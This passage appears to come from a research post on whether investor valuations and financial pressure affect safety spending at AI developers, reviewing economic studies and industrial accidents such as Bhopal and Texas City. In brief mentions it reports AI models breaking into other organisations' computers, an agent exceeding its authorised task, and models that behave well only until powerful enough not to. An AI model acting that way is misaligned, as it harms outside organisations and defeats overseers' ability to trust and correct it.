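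Investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion in early 2023 and at about $86 billion by the time it dissolved the safety team, so none of this happened because the company's value was falling. The rising valuation may even have hurt the team, because OpenAI was growing quickly and could use every spare chip to train or run a product. The episode is good evidence that safety research can lose a competition for computing power at a company with plenty of investors, but it doesn't show what managers do when investors lose interest.

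### Increases in 2026

Some safety efforts grew in 2026. In August, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is nearly 3% of the staff it had at the end of September. If each engineer costs the company $1 million a year, the total is $150 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing and infrastructure. Not all of this counts as safety spending, since reliability work also helps keep customers.

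Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for its rivals to do so. The company said it had developed new tools for evaluation and post-release monitoring for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the models it released in November, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. These are the company's own statements, and it has not said what either measure costs.

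After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added training pauses and stricter safety requirements. The main drawback of both is delay. Pausing a training run also wastes the money spent on its reserved chips, unless another team can use them. OpenAI has not said how many chips stood idle or what the pauses cost.

Both companies expanded this work when investors were valuing them more highly than ever, which fits the theory that owners with more to lose take more care. But the summer's security incidents could explain the increases just as well. Even if its value had been falling, Anthropic might have moved engineers to security after learning that its models had broken into other organisations' computers.

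### Safety decisions and valuations

The table lists the main safety decisions alongside the valuations at the time. The December 2025 figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025), and the lower valuation investors wanted for Anthropic comes from the same outlet's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*.

| Date | Valuation | What the company did |
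|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI: about $29 billion earlier that year | Promised 20% of its secured computing power to superalignment |
| May 2024 | OpenAI: about $86 billion | Dissolved the superalignment team |
| December 2025 | OpenAI: about $500 billion | Paused several new products to improve ChatGPT |
| May 2026 | Anthropic: $965 billion, with a share price 2.3 times February's | Said that new funding would support safety research, among other things |
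| August 2026 | Anthropic: share price estimates still rising | Moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: $852 billion in March, and about to seek more | Paused some training after the Hugging Face attack |
| October and November 2026 | OpenAI: target cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion | Continued to postpone releases |
| October and November 2026 | Anthropic: investors wanted $1.5–1.6 trillion instead of $2 trillion | Delayed the training of its next model |

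OpenAI's actions in December 2025 give some idea of what managers cut under pressure. Google had just released Gemini 3, which impressed users, and Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. According to internal memos, the company paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Asianet Newsable's list of paused projects did not include safety research. But the pressure came from a competitor, not from investors, and some of the employees temporarily moved to ChatGPT may have come from safety work.

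The fall in technology shares that began in October 2026 should have been a better test. The Nasdaq lost more than 11% between early October and 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By early December, no leading developer was publicly known to have cut its safety budget. This is only mildly reassuring, because many companies' budget cycles are longer than two months and outsiders would probably not notice a small cut. Funding was also still available, and Anthropic had no financial need to cut anything after its listing.

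None of the leading developers is known to have had a down round. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, came closer to the situation people worry about. It ran short of money in early 2024, laid off about a tenth of its staff that April, and sought a rescue until new investors stepped in that June. There is no public record of how many of those laid off worked on safety. Even if there were, we could learn little from a small maker of image software about a company that trains the most capable models.

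### Total spending and its share of the budget

A company can spend more on safety every year while safety's share of its total spending falls. Anthropic's computing bill rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety work had taken 5% of the first sum, or about $117 million, and Anthropic had then doubled it to $233 million, safety's share of the computing bill would still have fallen to 2.6%.

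Whether total safety spending or its share of the budget matters more depends on the kind of work. If researchers find a reliable way to detect when a model is lying, they may be able to use it on many later models, so the total spent on finding it matters more. But a company that releases twice as many models, each with more abilities to check, needs to do much more testing, so a falling share is a bad sign for testing.

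In a downturn, safety's share of the budget can rise while spending on safety falls. If a developer halves its spending on new models and cuts safety spending by a quarter, safety's share goes up even though fewer people are working on it. A campaigner who tracked only the share would report an improvement.

### Could less money make AI safer?

Developers use investors' money to build more powerful models, and those models create much of the risk. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI". Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. If investors provided less money, safety spending might fall, but developers would probably also train large models less often,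 which would give safety researchers and governments more time to prepare.

The usual reply is that managers would cut safety first, because it brings in little revenue and nobody outside would notice. To compare the two effects, let D be a developer's spending on new models and S its spending on safety, and suppose that:

chance of an accident = c × D^m ÷ S

The constant c sets the general level of danger, and m measures how quickly the danger grows with spending on new models. Suppose a developer spends $9 billion on new models and $1 billion on safety, has a 1% chance of an accident, and then loses a fifth of its budget.

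| How the developer saves $2 billion | New models | Safety | Chance of an accident if m = 1 | Chance of an accident if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts both by a fifth | $7.2 billion | $0.8 billion | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cuts only new models | $7.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Halves safety and cuts new models by a sixth | $7.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The numbers are invented, but they help show where people disagree. A small fall in funding lowers the risk if the percentage cut to safety is less than m times the percentage cut to new models. Someone who thinks danger grows very quickly with model size should therefore worry less about a funding shortage than someone who thinks it grows slowly. Nobody knows m, and it may well change as models improve.

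Safety budgets are also too small to solve a serious shortage of money. In the example, dismissing the whole safety staff would save the developer only half of what it needs, so it would also have to spend less on new models. The danger is greatest in a mild shortage, when managers can close the gap by cutting safety alone.

A developer with fixed contracts for computing power could lose many of its safety researchers while most of its chips were still training new models. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are an exception, because Anthropic can end them at short notice once their initial periods finish in early 2027. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is available, according to Tom's Hardware. Cancelling them would save far more than any cut to safety staff, but it would also slow the development of new models, so managers who believed they were in a race would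 probably resist it.

If investors abandoned only OpenAI, its rivals could hire its researchers and rent the chips it no longer needed, so the industry might hardly slow down. A general fall in funding would slow it more. But developers with cash could cheaply rent the data centres already built, so the industry might make up some of the delay within a few years.

A fall in share prices would also reduce the money available for safety work outside the companies. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to charity were worth about $165 billion at the closing price on 3 December but about $100 billion at the low of 25 November. The founders have not promised this money to AI safety, and most of it may go to other causes, but even 1% would be a very large sum for a field with perhaps 1,100 full-time workers. Independent researchers might be able to check on developers that were cutting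 corners, but if they relied on gifts of AI shares, their budgets would shrink in the same downturn.

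## Statistical studies of money and safety in other industries

Economists have tested the link between money and safety in industries that count their accidents. Airlines report crashes, US employers keep logs of injuries, and factories tell the government how much toxic waste they release. Most studies cover listed companies, because they publish their accounts.

The main difficulty is that a badly managed firm may have both low profits and many accidents, even if neither causes the other. Researchers often deal with this by comparing the same firm or factory in different years, so that lasting traits such as its location cancel out. They also look for events that brought money to some firms but not to others. Suppose a tax cut gives one group of factories a windfall, and their injuries fall from 4.0 to 3.6 per 100 workers. At similar factories without the windfall, injuries fall from 4.0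 to 3.9. The estimated effect of the windfall is the difference between the two declines, or 0.3 fewer injuries per 100 workers. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if injury rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the windfall.

### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked whether airlines have more accidents after less profitable years. She followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and measured profit by the operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax divided by sales. She used the previous year's margin, because a crash reduces profit in the year it happens. Her model was:

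expected accidents = departures × e^(b × operating margin + other factors)

The other factors include the average length of flights and the calendar year, since flying became much safer over the period. Rose estimated b at about −0.97, so a drop in the margin from 5% to zero would raise accidents by about 5%. For the airlines with the fewest flights, her estimates ranged from about −2.0 to −2.8, so the same drop would raise accidents by 11% to 15%. Profit had no clear effect at the largest airlines. Rose thought they might find it easier to raise money, or safety inspectors might watch them more closely.

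The link grew stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences in management probably don't explain it. The study's main weakness was its small number of accidents, an average of 1.3 per airline per year, of which only 0.17 were fatal. The 95% confidence interval for her main estimate just includes zero, and the accident data could not establish that small airlines differ from large ones.

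Less serious incidents are far more common, and they did show a clear difference by airline size. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Because airlines report these incidents themselves, this could mean that they flew less safely or that they reported more honestly.

In *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) found some evidence that debt affected the chance of an accident, but only at airlines with negative equity, which owe more than their assets are worth on paper. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) summarise this result in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, along with a 1992 result by Beard that is more closely related to valuation. Beard found that trucking companies with a higher equity value had fewer violations at roadside inspections.

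The airline result fits the theory of risk-shifting, in which owners gamble only when the firm's value is close to what it owes. Such airlines are probably uncommon and differ from healthy ones in many other ways, so the evidence is weak. The trucking result has a similar problem, because good managers could both raise a company's value and maintain its brakes.

### Injuries when firms are short of cash

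Cohn and Wardlaw studied whether workers get hurt more often when their employer is short of money. They combined company accounts with the injury logs that US workplaces submitted to the Bureau of Labor Statistics between 2002 and 2009. The data covered 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms. Like AI developers, these firms generally did not track their safety spending, so Cohn and Wardlaw used injuries as their measure instead.

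When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. That is slightly less than one extra injury at the average workplace, which had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year. Injuries serious enough to keep the worker at home for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Injuries were higher for at least two years after a rise in debt. They did not predict the firm's later debt, so accidents were probably not causing the borrowing.

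The results for cash were less consistent. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. An older study by Filer and Golbe even found that firms with more debt broke fewer safety rules, though it was small and did not make this comparison. Cohn and Wardlaw accepted that their figures on debt were not strong evidence of cause and effect, so they looked at three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

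| Event | Firms affected | Change in injuries compared with similar firms | Estimate for a cash flow change of 14.6% of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut on foreign profits brought home, 2004 | Firms with foreign profits | About 2.4% fewer | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Firms with a lot of debt falling due | About 2.8% more | 11.9% more |
| Changes in the oil price, 2002–2009 | Non-oil businesses owned by oil producers | About 2.2% fewer if the price doubled | 8.4% fewer |

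Cohn and Wardlaw emphasise the larger figures in the last column. These describe a change in cash flow about three times as large as the small changes most of these firms experienced, and they depend on rough estimates of how much cash each event brought in or took away.

Each test also has a flaw. Injury trends already differed between the two groups of firms before the credit crisis. The oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces, owned by 19 firms. The tax test is stronger, but when Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in one of their two models. The best argument for their conclusion is that the effect was in the same direction in all three tests, even though the events mostly affected different firms.

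These results are better evidence of the effects of a cash shortage than of the judgment-proof problem. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that an injury costs the firm roughly $99,000, mainly through higher wages and lost work. A listed company can easily pay that, even if its value falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so limited liability does not shield its owners from the cost. Testing the theory that owners ignore harm greater than their firm's value requires evidence from accidents that could bankrupt a firm, rather than from injuries such as sprained backs.

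### Pollution and the price of shares

Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, tested whether factories are more likely to release their waste instead of cleaning it up when money is scarce. They used US government records of toxic releases from 1990 to 2014, and judged how short of money each listed firm was partly from the wording of its public filings.

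They also studied three changes that made money easier for firms to get: the 2004 tax cut, a rise in the value of the land and buildings that firms could offer lenders as security, and a temporary rise in share prices caused by savers putting money into mutual funds. A fund that receives new money tends to buy more of the shares it already owns, which can raise their price without any news about the companies. Those companies can then sell new shares on better terms.

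In their summary of the study, Xu and Kim reported that toxic releases fell by 8% to 18%, and by about 14% on average, when money became easier to raise. The mutual fund test is especially useful because it separates the effect of a company's share price from the effect of its business health. It suggests that a higher valuation can reduce harm by making it cheaper to raise money, which is the reverse of the proposed explanation for how a lower valuation increases harm. But it tests only a rise in valuation, and only at listed companies.

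The effect was larger where enforcement was weak, and small polluters, which receive less attention from regulators, responded much more than large ones. Firms also spent more on cleaning up in areas with poor air quality, where penalties are heavier, and less elsewhere. A researcher who studied only one factory could therefore mistake a transfer of money between two sites for a real improvement.

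Xu and Kim's estimate of the cost to society is less convincing. They multiply a $7.14 million cut in a typical firm's yearly clean-up spending by $60 of harm per dollar, which gives $428 million. They estimate the loss from all firms over the whole period at about $8 billion. Nineteen such firms would exceed that total in a single year, so at least one of the figures probably doesn't mean what it appears to mean in the summary.

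Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, found a similar result by studying a different event. When a change in US monetary policy made it easier for some companies to borrow, their factories released less toxic waste and took more steps to prevent pollution.

### When more money makes work more dangerous

A boom gives a firm more cash to spend on safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated these two effects at US metal mines. World metal prices move for reasons a single mine can't control, so the researchers could observe what happened when a mine's product suddenly became more valuable.

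Charles and colleagues found that when the price of what mines produced rose, injuries rose substantially and mines broke more safety rules. But when a mine's parent company received extra cash without any change in that price, injuries fell. Suppose a mine earns $100,000 an hour and has to stop for two hours to inspect a tunnel roof, losing $200,000 in sales. If the price of the metal doubles, the inspection costs $400,000, and the owner is more tempted to skip it despite being able to afford it more easily. An April 2025 version of the paper reached the same conclusion.

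OpenAI's superalignment team lost its competition for chips in similar conditions, when the company's valuation was rising. A fall in valuation caused by weak demand could ease this pressure while reducing the budget. A fall caused only by nervous investors would be more worrying, because it would reduce the budget without easing the pressure.

The study's main limitation is that a mine can sell everything it digs up at the world price, whereas few other businesses can increase production in a boom without worrying about demand.

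### Profit targets and the people who watch them

Financial analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and a company that misses them even slightly can lose a lot of its market value. eBay's shares fell 22% in 2005 after it missed the forecast for its previous quarter by one cent a share. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether managers' efforts to avoid this make workers less safe. They looked for companies that had met the forecast exactly or just beaten it, since managers at these companies are more likely to have done something unusual to meet it.

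In data from 2002 to 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured each year at such companies, compared with one in 27 at others, according to OHS Insider, a trade publication that reported on the study. At a company with 10,000 workers, this would mean about 46 extra injuries a year. Injuries were more common at companies that had cut flexible spending, which includes training and supervision, and at those where each worker had produced more. This suggests that people were working faster or longer with less support.

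The comparison group includes companies that missed the forecast, so the result does not simply reflect poor performance. It also includes companies that cut safety and missed the forecast anyway, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. Caskey and Ozel still cannot observe what managers intended. A fast-growing company might have both overworked staff and profits close to the forecast for unrelated reasons.

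*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the effect was weaker where many workers belonged to unions, where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and where companies did a lot of work for the government, which can refuse contracts to firms with bad safety records. In each case, someone could penalize the company soon after an injury.

Airlines show a similar pattern. BYU News reported that Madsen, a researcher, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% by which profits differed from the airline's goal. An airline just short of its target could reach it by spending a little less on maintenance, but one far below could not. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously cut safety to reach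 a target.

Madsen's result partly contradicts Rose's, because her model predicts that a very bad year makes an airline more dangerous, while his predicts that it makes the airline safer. The two studies cover different periods and different airlines, and Rose did not test whether risk rises near the target. If Madsen is right, an average across all airlines could hide most of the effect.

Scrutiny from investors can also help workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. The link was stronger where unions were rare and companies had weak internal controls, perhaps because analysts partly made up for the missing oversight. Managers at companies with more analysts also talked about safety more often on calls with investors. But analysts may simply prefer to follow well-run companies, so this result should not be given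 more weight than Caskey and Ozel's.

### What happens after a change of owner

In a private equity buyout, an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and hopes to sell it at a profit a few years later. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) found that injuries per worker fell by 11% to 15% from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, even though debt seems to increase injuries. They followed 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed US companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared each with similar workplaces in the same industry.

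Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations, so the new owners were probably not just hiding injuries. Injuries fell less when a buyout involved more debt, which fits the earlier result. Something else about these buyouts must have outweighed the debt. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected far more information about daily operations. One former private equity executive said that owners sometimes expected profits to fall for two years while they invested, a freedom that a listed company does not have.

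Injuries also fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded often. In a 2018 version of their paper, Cohn and colleagues linked the improvement to relief from short-term market pressure, but they later called this conclusion speculative. That seems right, because such companies may differ from others in many ways, and executives have a reason to speak well of their own deals. Private equity firms might also choose to buy companies where safety was about to improve anyway.

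Private equity had the opposite effect in nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that patients were 11% more likely to die if they entered a home owned by private equity. Comparing death rates alone would have hidden this, because these homes took in healthier patients. The researchers therefore used records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and the distance between each patient and nearby homes. People tend to choose a home close to where they live, and living near one owned by private equity should not make anyone sicker. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), explains that they also compared each home before and after the purchase.

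The number of nurses fell, and the homes complied less well with care standards. The 11% figure applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and other patients might have fared better or worse.

From the late 1990s, US electric utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete for customers. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with those that were not sold. She found that safety improved on several measures while the reactors produced more electricity, although some policymakers had feared that profit-seeking owners would neglect safety. The US has only about a hundred reactors and none melted down during the period she studied, so her results concern minor events and not disasters.

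### Why the results on ownership disagree

An owner who wants more profit will look for whatever is cheapest to improve or neglect. Whether safety is improved or neglected depends on the business.

| | Workers at listed companies after a buyout | Patients in nursing homes | Nuclear plants after a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person at risk judge the danger? | Often, and may ask for higher pay | Rarely | Neighbours can't |
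| Does poor safety interrupt the owner's income? | Yes, when an injury stops work | Hardly | Yes, the reactor earns nothing while it is shut |
| How close is the supervision? | Occasional inspections | Inspections, but care standards still slipped | Government inspectors work at every plant |
| Result under profit-seeking owners | Fewer injuries | More deaths | Safer on minor events |

Lost income during shutdowns seems to matter most. A utility with regulated prices could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, while a competing company loses the sales. The new owners of a reactor therefore had a strong reason to maintain it well, which usually makes it safer. Nursing homes lack this link between profit and safety. Constantine Yannelis, one of Gupta's co-authors, said in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that homes have little financial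 reason to improve care or even to keep patients alive. Their profit margins are only 1% or 2%, so a small saving on nurses can double the owner's profit. For instance, if staff costs are half of revenue, cutting them by 4% adds two percentage points to the margin.

Customers who can judge quality would restrain an owner, but many people enter a nursing home when they are ill and have little time to compare. Strict supervision can also restrain owners, and the pollution study is the best evidence for that, because the same firm behaved differently in places with different rules. The nuclear plants had both a strict regulator and a strong reason to keep running, so the nuclear study can't separate the effects of the two.

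In *From Wall Street to Work Floor*, Olsson and Tåg (2026) reviewed the research on how buyouts affect workers and found that the effects vary with the type of deal, the worker's job and the country's institutions.

### Private firms and the missing study of down rounds

Private firms might care less about short-term results, because they have no daily share price to protect. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015), the best-known evidence for this, compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested substantially more and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to news about profits, as one would expect if investors' impatience were the cause.

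Their study measures investment in general, not safety. They also assume that private firms face less short-term pressure because they have few owners, who usually also run them. That assumption fits a family manufacturer better than an AI laboratory whose outside shareholders hope to sell within a few years.

The buyout study allows a rough check of whether relief from stock market pressure made listed companies safer. If it did, companies that were already private should not improve in the same way after a buyout. Cohn and colleagues found no change in injuries at private companies after private equity bought them, but they had only 2,051 such workplaces, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

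None of these studies measures safety after a down round or after a fall in the estimated value of a private firm. Xu and Kim's test of share prices comes closest. A direct study would be possible in principle, because nearly 250,000 US workplaces report their injuries to the government every year. A researcher could match these reports to a list of funding rounds and compare firms that sold shares at a lower price with similar firms that did not. For injury rates r₁ and r₂, each group would need roughly this many worker-years (one person working for one year):

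worker-years = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4.0 to 4.4 injuries per 100 workers, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a study would need about 41,000 worker-years in each group, or a year of data from roughly 200 firms with 200 employees each. That is feasible for firms that run warehouses or factories. At software firms, where injuries might be a tenth as common, a study would need ten times as many worker-years to detect the same proportional rise.

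The researcher would still have to account for firms that hide a fall in value or cut spending before the round. Because a down round usually follows bad news about the business, the study would also need something like the mutual fund test, in which money became scarcer for reasons unrelated to the firm.

### Which results carry over to AI developers

Of these findings, the mining result probably applies best to AI developers. They have sold almost as much computing power as they can obtain, and delaying a model costs them more when customers are waiting for it. Their safety may therefore suffer in a boom as well as in a slump, and watching only for falling valuations would miss the risk in a boom.

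Supervision is probably important in AI too. Money affected safety most at small airlines, small polluters and factories in loosely regulated areas. AI developers face much lighter supervision than nuclear plants do. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it can presumably also ask them to leave. A small, uninspected laboratory that is running out of money resembles the dangerous cases in these studies more than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

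Profit targets will matter more to Anthropic now that it is listed and analysts can publish forecasts of its results. If the pattern at other listed companies holds, the time to worry is when Anthropic is about to miss a forecast narrowly, not when it is far below one. Private developers have no quarterly forecasts to meet, but staged payments from investors could have a similar effect.

It is harder to say which of the three ownership results would apply to an AI developer. A fault that makes a model unavailable immediately reduces sales, so the developer's owners have the same reason to prevent it as a reactor's owner. But misuse that harms only people who aren't customers may not interrupt sales, so nursing homes are a closer comparison for that kind of risk.

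Workers' self-interest protects the public less at an AI developer than at a factory. The Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing (2024) reported preliminary evidence that US workplaces have fewer accidents when employees own shares through a company plan, and that injuries fall about two years after a firm adopts one. Those employees are themselves at risk of injury in an accident. Staff at an AI developer also own shares, but most of the people a dangerous model could hurt do not work there.

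The numerical results for airlines cannot be applied to OpenAI, because the history of airlines contains no evidence of how a margin as low as OpenAI's affects safety. Airlines' operating margins in Rose's data typically differed by less than ten percentage points. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue, so its margin was below −100%.

The studies also cover common accidents. Most workplace injuries come from falls, heavy lifting and contact with objects, and a firm can learn from hundreds of them a year. The AI accidents that people fear most are rare or have never happened. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening at a developer each year, and a shortage of money doubles that chance. By the same formula, a researcher would need about 23,500 company-years of data from developers with enough money and another 23,500 from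 developers without enough. With ten leading developers, that would take more than 4,000 years.

Researchers could instead count smaller incidents, such as an AI agent going beyond its authorised task. Rose did something similar when she combined fatal and non-fatal accidents, assuming that both have the same causes. That assumption is reasonable for aircraft, since a fault in the landing gear may kill everyone or no one. For AI, it would hold if the mistakes that let an agent get into another company's computers could also lead to a catastrophe, but not if the worst accidents came from abilities that current models don't have, or from models that behave well only until they are powerful enough that they no longer have to.

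## Accidents at firms under financial pressure

The worst industrial disasters are too rare for statistical studies, but investigators can read the emails and budgets behind a single accident and sometimes show who refused to pay for what. Listed companies owned the plants at Bhopal and Texas City, so those accidents show the possible effects of a tight budget but not of a fall in a private firm's valuation. Limetree Bay, OceanGate and Cruise were private, although the listed car maker General Motors owned most of Cruise.

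### Bhopal: a plant that lost money

Union Carbide, a US chemical company listed in New York, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran a pesticide plant in Bhopal, and Indian investors owned the rest. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. Farmers bought much less pesticide than the company had expected, and by 1984 the plant was losing money and running far below capacity.

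Two international trade union federations reported in 1985 that managers at the Bhopal plant had cut the crew in the methyl isocyanate unit from twelve to six. Several safety systems were also out of use. Managers had turned off the refrigeration that kept the liquid cold, the scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby, and the flare that should have burned the gas was missing a section of pipe.

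On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate. The mixture heated up, and poisonous gas spread over the city of Bhopal while people slept. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report on a later accident, mentions several thousand known deaths. Estimates that include people who died in later years are much higher.

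Investigators agreed that water had caused the reaction at Bhopal but disagreed about how it got into the tank. Indian government scientists blamed the plant's design and the way it was run, while Union Carbide blamed a disgruntled worker. Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction in either case, but the scrubber and flare were not designed for so much gas and might have failed to stop it even in working order. The plant's losses are a plausible reason for the missing staff and the idle refrigeration, but nobody has traced the decisions behind them as closely as investigators later traced those at Texas City.

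### Texas City: savings at a profitable refinery

London-listed BP acquired its Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. On 23 March 2005, workers restarted a unit there after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed and shot out of an open stack, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people in or near temporary office trailers, injured 180, and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

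The stack was not connected to a flare, which would have disposed of flammable vapour more safely. In 1993 Amoco turned down a $400 million project to replace all such stacks at the refinery. In 2002 engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe wide enough to serve this unit too. A narrower pipe would save $150,000. The refinery manager told them to build only what BP had already approved and to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".

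The $150,000 was the difference in cost between two pipes, and connecting the unit would presumably have cost more. Even a $15 million connection would have been worth the money if it reduced the chance of a $1.5 billion accident by more than one percentage point. The manager probably did not make that comparison, because he was under pressure to save money and did not know what future regulations would require.

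The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, found that other economies and deadlines had also contributed.

| What managers cut or put off | What happened on the day |
|---|---|
| They merged two control-room jobs in 1999 and later added a third unit to the same job | One operator watched three units during a dangerous start-up |
| They reduced the central training staff from 28 to 8 | Operators did not recognise that the tower was overfilling |
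| They did not pay for training simulators | Operators had not practised rare emergencies |
| They restarted the unit without repairing equipment they knew was faulty | The gauge gave a false reading |

The repairs depended on time as well as money. Managers had identified three faulty pieces of equipment, including the gauge, but the maintenance schedule had no time left to fix them. The operator in the control room had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, and the Board thought that tiredness had probably affected his judgement.

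The Texas City refinery had been poorly maintained for years. Its managers reduced maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco. After BP merged with Amoco, BP's chief executive told every business unit to cut its cash costs by at least 25%. Managers at Texas City came close to that target. They cut inspection staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. The head of another BP refinery thought the target was unsafe after so many earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut, so a determined manager had some room to resist.

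BP's leaders had repeated warnings before the explosion. An internal study in 2002 found serious concerns about a major accident, and a follow-up attributed the refinery's condition to the fall in maintenance spending. In 2003 BP's own auditors complained of a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent the money they had instead of asking for enough to deal with known risks. Three workers died at the site in 2004. BP's refining executives nevertheless asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and the head of the refinery persuaded them to restore less than half of it. On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, a safety plan said that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

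The refinery made a profit of over $1 billion in 2004, the most in its history and more than any other BP refinery, so a shortage of cash at BP did not cause these events. Executives still thought the refinery earned too little for the capital it used. The case therefore resembles the US metal mines that became more dangerous when business was good, rather than a firm whose investors had pulled out.

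BP also measured the wrong things when it set staff bonuses. Costs determined half of the bonus and safety determined a tenth. BP measured safety by the rate of ordinary injuries, which was falling while the number of leaks and other releases rose by 52%, from 399 to 607 a year. After BP stopped counting unfinished safety tasks in the bonus formula, workers completed fewer safety tasks on time.

Even the total spent on maintenance at Texas City was misleading, because much of the recent increase had paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An industry comparison showed that the refinery spent more than similar ones, so managers set a goal of closing the gap with a 25% cut. An AI developer's total safety spending could mislead investors in the same way if it included the cost of cleaning up after incidents, because neglect would then increase the total.

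The Board concluded that cost-cutting and a failure to invest had left the refinery vulnerable to catastrophe. Its chair, Merritt (2007), told Congress that an across-the-board cut was particularly imprudent given the age and condition of some of the plants BP had bought. BP disagreed, and a spokesperson said its own inquiry had not named budget decisions as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*.

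The Board has the better argument, because it reviewed more than 30,000 documents and could name particular safety measures that managers had refused to fund. Its word "vulnerable" also allows for causes that had little to do with money. BP had put the trailers near the unit mainly for convenience. US safety inspectors had cited a similar stack in 1992 but withdrew the citation in a settlement and never returned to check. Without the budget cuts, the accident would have been less likely but still possible.

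### Limetree Bay: a late restart with new owners

The Limetree Bay refinery is on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. Its previous owner closed it in 2012 and later went bankrupt. The private equity firm ArcLight and the trading company Freepoint formed Limetree in 2016 to buy it, according to BloombergQuint's *Limetree Bay Refinery Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy Protection*. Inside Climate News' *As Harsh Financial Realities Emerge* gives the price as $190 million.

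Restarting the refinery cost far more. In 2018 Limetree announced a funding plan of about $1.3 billion. By February 2021, Brugger was describing the restart as a $1.6 billion project (*Greens challenge permit for troubled Virgin Islands refinery*, 2021), though the two figures may not cover the same costs. The owners had hoped to restart by the end of 2019, in time for new limits on sulphur in ships' fuel, but they began selling fuel more than a year late (Oil & Gas Journal, *Limetree Bay restarts long-idled St. Croix refinery*, 2021).

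The delay cost ArcLight hundreds of millions of dollars, and in 2020 it gave up control to EIG, an energy investment firm that had led one group of Limetree's lenders. EIG put in hundreds of millions more, according to VI Consortium's *ArcLight Partners, No Longer a Major Partner in Limetree Bay, Parts Ways*. A refinery has to pay interest even when it produces nothing. If Limetree had borrowed half of the planned $1.3 billion at 10%, it would have owed $65 million a year before it sold any fuel.

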